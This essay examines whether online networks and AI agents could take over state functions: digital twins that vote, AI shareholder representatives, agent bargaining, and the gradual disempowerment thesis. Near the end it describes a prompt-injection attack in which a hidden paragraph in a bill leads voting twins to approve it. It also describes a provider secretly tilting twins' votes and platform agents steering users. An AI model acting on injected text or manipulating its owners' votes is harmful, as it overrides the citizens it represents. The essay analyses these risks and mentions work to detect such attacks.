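In an essay for the European University Institute's Global Governance Programme, De Filippi points out that networks already do several things that once defined a state, though on a smaller scale. They issue currencies, make rules that their members follow, provide some welfare and negotiate with governments. De Filippi expects them to exist alongside states. A bolder proponent could argue that networks can replace a state without overthrowing it if its citizens gradually stop using it. Citizens would register their companies in one network,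 settle disputes in another and insure themselves in a third, until the state still had its legal powers but rarely exercised them.

Powers do lapse in this way. The British monarch can still refuse to approve a law, but none has done so since 1708. Governments have also handed functions to network bodies on purpose. Until 2016 the United States supervised the internet's central directory of names and addresses through a contract with ICANN, a nonprofit organisation. It then let the contract expire and left the job to ICANN and the companies, engineers, governments and user groups that take part in it. For this function, replacement in the strict sense has come close, but it is not complete because ICANN is a corporation under Californian law. In 2020 ICANN blocked the sale of the registry for ".org" addresses to a private equity firm two weeks after California's attorney general urged it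 to.

The functions an online community could take over are those where members mostly want the same thing and exclusion is an adequate punishment. For example, all internet users want an address to lead to one place, so few are tempted to break away from the shared address system. Registers, technical standards and arbitration between traders who have left deposits are reasonable candidates.

It is unclear whether online communities can take over the state's role in providing money. Bitcoin has lasted since 2009 without a central bank. But nearly all the digital coins that people use for their stable value are tied to the US dollar, so the networks that carry them are spreading a state's currency. El Salvador began requiring businesses to accept bitcoin in 2021 and dropped the requirement in 2025, after few people had used it for everyday purchases.

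Taxation is difficult for an online community to take over gradually, because the other functions of the state depend on it. Suppose the ten richest residents of a town pay half of its taxes, in equal shares, and five of them move their business and legal residence into a network that charges less. The move is peaceful, and the five may get better service than before, but the town loses a quarter of its revenue. Its hospital still has as many patients as it had the year before, and the network has not taken on their care.

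## Would AI agents acting for each citizen change the answer?

Online organisations have trouble getting their members to do the work of governing, as low turnout in DAOs and the Pirate Party showed. An AI agent could read every proposal and compare every offer, so some writers want each citizen to have one. In one plan, the agent votes on its owner's behalf. In another, it negotiates for its owner with other people's agents, and private agreements replace many laws.

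Agents that run private errands are already on the market. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot can detect that its owner's internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal, watch for apartments that suit her, or request a refund once she approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that it can also sign in to websites for her, and *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it will soon have its own email address. Meta sells a rival called Muse.

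None of the everyday tasks on OpenAI's list involves voting, but an agent that can compare internet contracts could presumably compare party manifestos too. Dots ask their owners to approve purchases, and it is unclear how this would apply to politics. Having to approve each of her agent's votes would save a citizen only part of the work, but without that step she would be leaving the decision to the agent.

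### A twin that votes

In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo introduced the idea of augmented democracy, in which AI agents help citizens take part in many more decisions than they do now. In its boldest form, every citizen has a digital twin, an AI model of her political preferences. The twin learns from her past choices, predicts her opinion of each new bill, and votes accordingly. She could avoid the package deal Wolff complained about, because her twin can vote with the left on schools and the right on taxes.

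Giving each citizen control of her own agent differs from electing an AI politician. Voters have shown little interest in AI politicians so far. In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, an "AI mayor" won 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022 (Gudiño-Rosero, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, doctoral thesis, 2026).

One chapter of the thesis, written with Hidalgo, tests how well language models can predict people's choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers used a website that showed them two policies at a time and asked which they preferred. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the answers of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's answers from personal details such as age, education and political leaning.

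The best model correctly predicted which of two policies a person preferred 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models also beat a simple rule that left-wing people always prefer Lula's policies and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. They were right in 65 to 77% of cases even when both policies came from the same candidate, where the rule doesn't apply, so they had captured something about people's views beyond party loyalty.

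The best model still got nearly one choice in four wrong, but in the Pirate Party, members and the human delegates they chose had voted the same way only 61% of the time before the delegation. The two figures come from very different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but a twin could make many mistakes and still represent its owner better than a typical delegate does.

The models predicted liberals better than conservatives, and people with a college education better than those without. Some models often changed their answer when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that language models are not yet ready for a full system of augmented democracy. The tested models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are far more capable.

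Twins may be more useful for finding out what a group wants than for casting votes. The answers of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained only about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with all 267. Adding a model's predictions for about a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised the figure to about 75%. A town council could use this method to learn more from a small survey, which would improve the council without replacing it.

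### When the errors do not cancel

High accuracy for individuals can hide large errors for groups. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave two language models short profiles of nearly 11,000 Americans who had told a survey how they voted for president in 2012, 2016 or 2020. Each profile listed race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. The models had to guess whether the person had voted for the Democrat or the Republican.

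The table shows the results for the more advanced model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last three columns give the predicted Democratic share minus the actual share, in percentage points.

| Election | Votes guessed correctly | Error in the overall result | Men | Women | People with at most a high school education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 82% | 2.6 points | −8.5 | +3.3 | −4.7 |
| 2016 | 83% | 0.1 points | −9.4 | +8.6 | −7.6 |
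| 2020 | 85% | 3.1 points | −10.6 | +3.5 | −10.8 |

The model exaggerated real differences. Men voted Democratic less often than women, but the model predicted a gap about three times the real one. In 2016 the errors for men and women cancelled almost exactly, so the overall result alone would have made the model look nearly perfect.

Errors for different groups do not always cancel out. Suppose a proposal would win by 52 to 48 if everybody voted in person, with 60% support in a group that makes up 30% of voters. If the twins represent everyone else correctly but put this group's support at 50%, the proposal loses 0.3 × 10 = 3 points and fails by 49 to 51, even though as few as 3% of all twins may have voted wrongly.

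Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of people, so its mistakes were not random and repeating the question does not help. Telling it to avoid under-representing the voter's racial or ethnic community increased the error in some cases. For Native Americans in 2020, the error rose from 12 points to 26, though this group had only 89 people.

Leaving out some personal details, but not others, made the predictions more accurate. When Qi and colleagues removed gender from the 2020 profiles, Claude's largest error for men or women fell by 42%. Removing race had the opposite effect, and left the predicted Democratic share of Black voters 18.5 points too low. Designers therefore cannot tell in advance which facts about a citizen her twin should use. They have to check against real votes, and there will be few of those once twins cast most of the votes. One solution would be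 to have a random sample of citizens vote themselves on every question.

These profiles contained very little information. A twin that had worked for its owner for years would have far more, and that may matter more than the quality of the model. In the 2020 data, Llama 3.1 8B was about as accurate as Claude, a much larger model, which suggests that having only six facts about a person limits how accurate a guess can be.

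### Company votes as a trial run

Shareholder meetings would be a safer place than parliament to try out AI representatives. People who invest through mutual funds usually leave their votes to the fund's managers, who know little about what the investors want. Some funds now let investors choose a general voting policy from a menu, but only 2% of eligible investors did so in a Vanguard pilot. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an AI representative instead.

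The representative would ask the investor about her views and estimate the probability that she would support each proposal. The fund would average these probabilities, weighted by each person's investment. If three investors own 50%, 30% and 20% of a fund, and their probabilities are 90%, 20% and 40%, support is 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 59%. The fund could cast either 59% or all of its votes in favour. Each investor would receive an explanation of how her representative voted and could correct it.

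Fulay and colleagues also cite evidence that long interviews make a model's predictions of a person's views more accurate and less biased. Since hardly any small investors vote now, even a mediocre representative might bring the result closer to what they want. The test would help show how accurate the representatives are and whether people read the explanations. It would be less useful for learning about politics, because investors in a fund mostly share an interest in its returns and can sell if they disagree.

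In the proposal's more ambitious second stage, the representative votes as the investor would if she had plenty of time and knowledge. Whether it does so is much harder to verify, because the better-informed investor does not exist. Researchers could brief a sample of investors thoroughly and compare their votes with the predictions, but the result would depend partly on who wrote the briefing.

### Bargaining instead of legislating

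Other proposals would have agents make deals so that fewer questions need a vote at all. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, expects agents to bring people close to the costless bargaining that the Coase theorem assumes. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. One example concerns diesel trucks on a residential street:

1. A family's agent knows that their child has asthma, and sets a high price for letting a truck through.
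2. The delivery company's agent adds up the prices of all the households on the street and compares the total with the cost of a detour.
3. The truck either pays the residents or takes another route.
4. In an emergency, such as a neighbour who is in labour and needs to get to hospital, the agents drop the price to zero.

The city would not need to ban trucks from the street. Similarly, a developer could buy the neighbours' consent to a new building, and a health insurer could offer a discount to customers who buy less sugar. On matters that Krier thinks money should not decide, each agent would have an equal vote, which it could delegate to someone its owner trusts.

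Many economists, like Krier, expect agents to make deals easier to make. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues predict that agents will greatly reduce transaction costs and people will attempt things that are too much trouble today. But they also expect congestion. If anyone's agent can write a tailored job application in seconds, employers will receive so many that good candidates become harder to find. A careful application is also no longer a sign that the applicant really wants the job. The same could happen to a planning office that receives ten thousand well-argued objections to a minor project.

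A small market run by agents has already worked. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how, in December 2025, the AI company had its model Claude interview 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. The employees' agents then haggled for a week without consulting them and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees exchanged the goods, and one received a snowboard identical to one he already owned. In a survey, participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The participants were colleagues trading mostly cheap items, which is easier than settling a dispute between strangers.

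### Why good deals can still fail

People are still tempted to bluff when bargaining is quick and easy. Suppose Boris has a right to quiet on Sundays and Carla wants to practise the drums. Quiet is worth €40 to him and practice is worth €60 to her, so both would gain from a deal at €50. But each knows only that the other's figure is equally likely to be any amount from €0 to €100. Boris's agent secretly submits a demand, and Carla's agent secretly submits an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the demand, Carla pays Boris the average of the two and may play.

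Boris's agent can get him a better price by demanding more than €40, but it risks losing the deal. In the standard solution, where each agent's strategy is the best response to the other's, Boris's agent demands two-thirds of his figure plus €25, or about €52. Carla's agent offers two-thirds of hers plus €8.33, or about €48, so the deal fails and the two lose €20 of possible benefit between them. With these strategies, they reach a deal only if the practice is worth at least €25 more to Carla than the quiet is to Boris.

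Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that changing the rules cannot solve this problem. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation, when neither can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. If taking part is voluntary and nobody from outside adds money, no procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens. In the drum example, the best procedure completes only 56% of the worthwhile trades but captures 84% of the possible gains, because the trades that fail are those with the least to gain.

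Most neighbours could accept that. The problem also shrinks in markets with many buyers and sellers, so a truck with ten possible routes can probably find a reasonable price. It gets worse when one party needs the consent of many people. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that the chance of agreement can then fall towards zero as the number of people grows, even if the group as a whole would gain.

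Krier recognises that a homeowner could demand an absurd sum from a developer, and proposes that neighbours form a bargaining club. Each would privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would turn the entries into a single offer. Krier argues that owners would do best to answer honestly because everybody gets the same price. But if three owners would accept €10,000, €12,000 and €20,000, the common price has to be €20,000. The third owner can raise it to €25,000 by exaggerating, and may well do so if he thinks the developer can afford it. Krier also suggests taxing owners on the value they claim, which would restrain him, but a voluntary club cannot tax someone who refuses to join.

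Agents could avoid the theorem by proving to each other what their owners really want. Carla and Boris would then see at once that a deal was possible. But Krier also wants people to have complete privacy over what their agents know about them, and Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to withhold information when doing so gets their owners a better price.

In experiments, agents reach agreement more often than the theory might suggest. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer knew how strong demand for a product was and the seller did not. The agents agreed in 98.9% of cases, and their deals captured 95.4% of the possible gains. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideal bargainers. If each extra round reduces the gains, as the experiment assumed, the delay uses up 21 to 34% of the possible gains, though the real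 loss may be trivial when a round takes seconds. This is not a direct test of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because only the buyer had private information.

### Who gets the better deal?

Efficient deals can still be unfair. Suppose residents have a right to clean air and truck operators must pay them to drive past. A family that is behind on its rent might accept €2 a truck, while a rich family a few streets away holds out for €50. The trucks will all go down the poorer street. If operators instead have the right to drive anywhere, residents have to pay them to stay away, and the poorer family can't. Krier concedes that wealth affects what people will accept and that somebody must decide who starts with which rights, but leaves that decision to democratic politics. A parliament would therefore still have to settle the most contentious part of environmental policy.

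People may also have agents of unequal quality. Krier compares agents to phones, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anybody else's. *Project Deal* suggests otherwise. In a parallel experiment, Anthropic secretly gave some participants a weaker version of Claude. The stronger version sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. Participants nevertheless rated the two versions' deals as equally fair.

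Public money could narrow this gap. Krier proposes vouchers that would guarantee everyone a decent agent, much as a state pays for public defenders. But Shahidi and colleagues think an agent may negotiate better when it has more computing power. If so, a company with millions at stake can always spend more than a household with a voucher.

Agreements also need enforcing. A program can hold small sums and pay them out automatically, and a bad reputation will deter some cheats. But if a delivery company refuses to pay for the air it has polluted, Krier expects the residents to go to court. Under Krier's proposal, the state keeps its police, courts and power to define property, but gives up much of its detailed regulation. Agents would therefore not replace the state, though they would let people bypass some ministries on matters such as noise and traffic.

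Faster bargaining would also not remove people's reasons for staying out of a voluntary agreement, such as the one in which households shared the cost of street lighting. Krier writes that agents could organise 10,000 residents against a polluter in a nanosecond. But an agent acting in one household's interest would also work out, faster than its owner could, that the household does best if the others pay.

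### Millions of delegates on a few models

A few companies would probably supply the models behind most of the millions of twins. Condorcet's jury theorem depends on independent judgments, but if one model misreads a bill, every twin that uses it may make the same mistake at the same time. Fulay and colleagues recall the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading worsened a sudden fall in US share prices because so many programs reacted in the same way.

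Using several models would only partly help. The two models Qi and colleagues tested came from different companies, yet both underestimated the Democratic vote among men and among less educated people in all three elections.

A provider could also tilt the results on purpose. If one company ran the twins of half the electorate, an update that made 2% of them switch to the losing side would move 1% of all votes, enough to turn 50.5 to 49.5 into 49.5 to 50.5. This might also happen by accident, since models from different companies already behave differently. When both sides in Liang and Xu's negotiations used the same company's models, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40% with OpenAI, 50% with Google and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen.

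Both Gudiño-Rosero and Krier expect competition to limit such abuse, because citizens could switch to another provider. This argument is reasonable for an agent that keeps booking bad hotels, but weaker for politics, where people may never find out that their twin voted differently from how they would have. Participants in *Project Deal* did not notice their disadvantage even when they could see a price.

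Switching may also be difficult. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between agents that people bring with them and "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its users as a bowling alley lends shoes. The platform's own agent is often more convenient and better connected, but it may steer users towards whatever suits the platform. The platform can also restrict outside agents. A government that ran the voting platform and supplied the default twin could do both.

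Outsiders can attack twins too. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions to an AI model in text it will read. For example, someone drafting a bill could add a paragraph that no human reader would take seriously but that causes the twins to approve the bill. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis tests ways to detect such attacks in online deliberation. Independent auditors could help by running the same citizen profiles through a model before and after each update, but someone would need the authority to make companies cooperate.

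### Would citizens still have views?

Voting through a twin could change the citizen as well as the result. A person has less reason to read about a hospital closure and argue about it with her neighbours if her twin will vote on it for her. Fulay and colleagues worry that investors who rely too much on AI representatives may become less able to understand the decisions.

This would also make measurements of the twins' accuracy unreliable. A twin learns from its owner's opinions, so if the owner stops forming new ones, it has to guess from old ones. If she then reads the twin's explanation and agrees with it, the prediction will look accurate, although her opinion came from the twin. A study that finds 95% agreement after ten years of augmented democracy might therefore be measuring how well the twins persuade people.

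Agents could also get people more involved in politics. An agent might tell its owner about the one bill this month that affects her, explain both sides and ask what she thinks. That would be a gain for someone who now ignores politics. Much depends on whether the agent votes by default or waits for her answer, and companies that sell convenience will probably prefer voting by default.

### Gradual disempowerment

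In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researchers Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues apply a similar worry to the whole of society. They argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling and without anybody abolishing elections. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
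2. AI can increasingly fill these roles, and companies and governments that let it do so will outcompete those that hold back.
3. Institutions then depend less on people and have less reason to care what they want.
4. A loss of influence in one area weakens people in others. A company that needs few workers, for example, can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that suit it.
5. People may eventually be unable to reverse the process, even if most of them would like to.

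The third step fits the history of England's parliament, which gained power because kings needed taxes. By contrast, several governments that rely on oil revenue have ruled without much consent from their citizens. A state that got most of its income from a few AI companies might be tempted to do the same. Even perfectly accurate twins would offer little protection, since their votes would count only as long as the government respected the result.

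One reply is that many people have little influence to lose. Fulay and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment is a serious risk of AI representation in general, but point out that small investors hardly vote now, so AI representatives could give them more say. The same may be true of citizens who never vote. This argument does not address the risk to people who vote now and would stop paying attention.

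Krier's essay suggests another reply, that capable and loyal agents would make individuals stronger. They could warn their owners of a harmful law, find allies and watch officials more closely than any newspaper can. This is plausible if the agents are loyal, but agents that are each loyal to their own owner can still harm their owners as a group. A shopkeeper's agent may rightly advise her to replace her last employee with AI because her competitors have done so, even if every shopkeeper would prefer a town where people still had jobs.

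The claim that institutions serve only those they need is also doubtful. States spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, and on children, who do not vote. People could also vote to tax AI companies and share the proceeds while they still have the power. A defender of the argument can answer that pensioners vote, that children have parents who vote and pay taxes, and that no state has yet had to look after a whole population whose work it did not need.

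The second step is the easiest to observe, because employment and tax figures will show how quickly AI takes over people's roles. The fifth is much harder to judge in advance. Any owner in the apartment building could switch off her agent and go to the next meeting herself, but after ten years of leaving the boiler, the roof fund and the accounts to it, she might not know what to ask.
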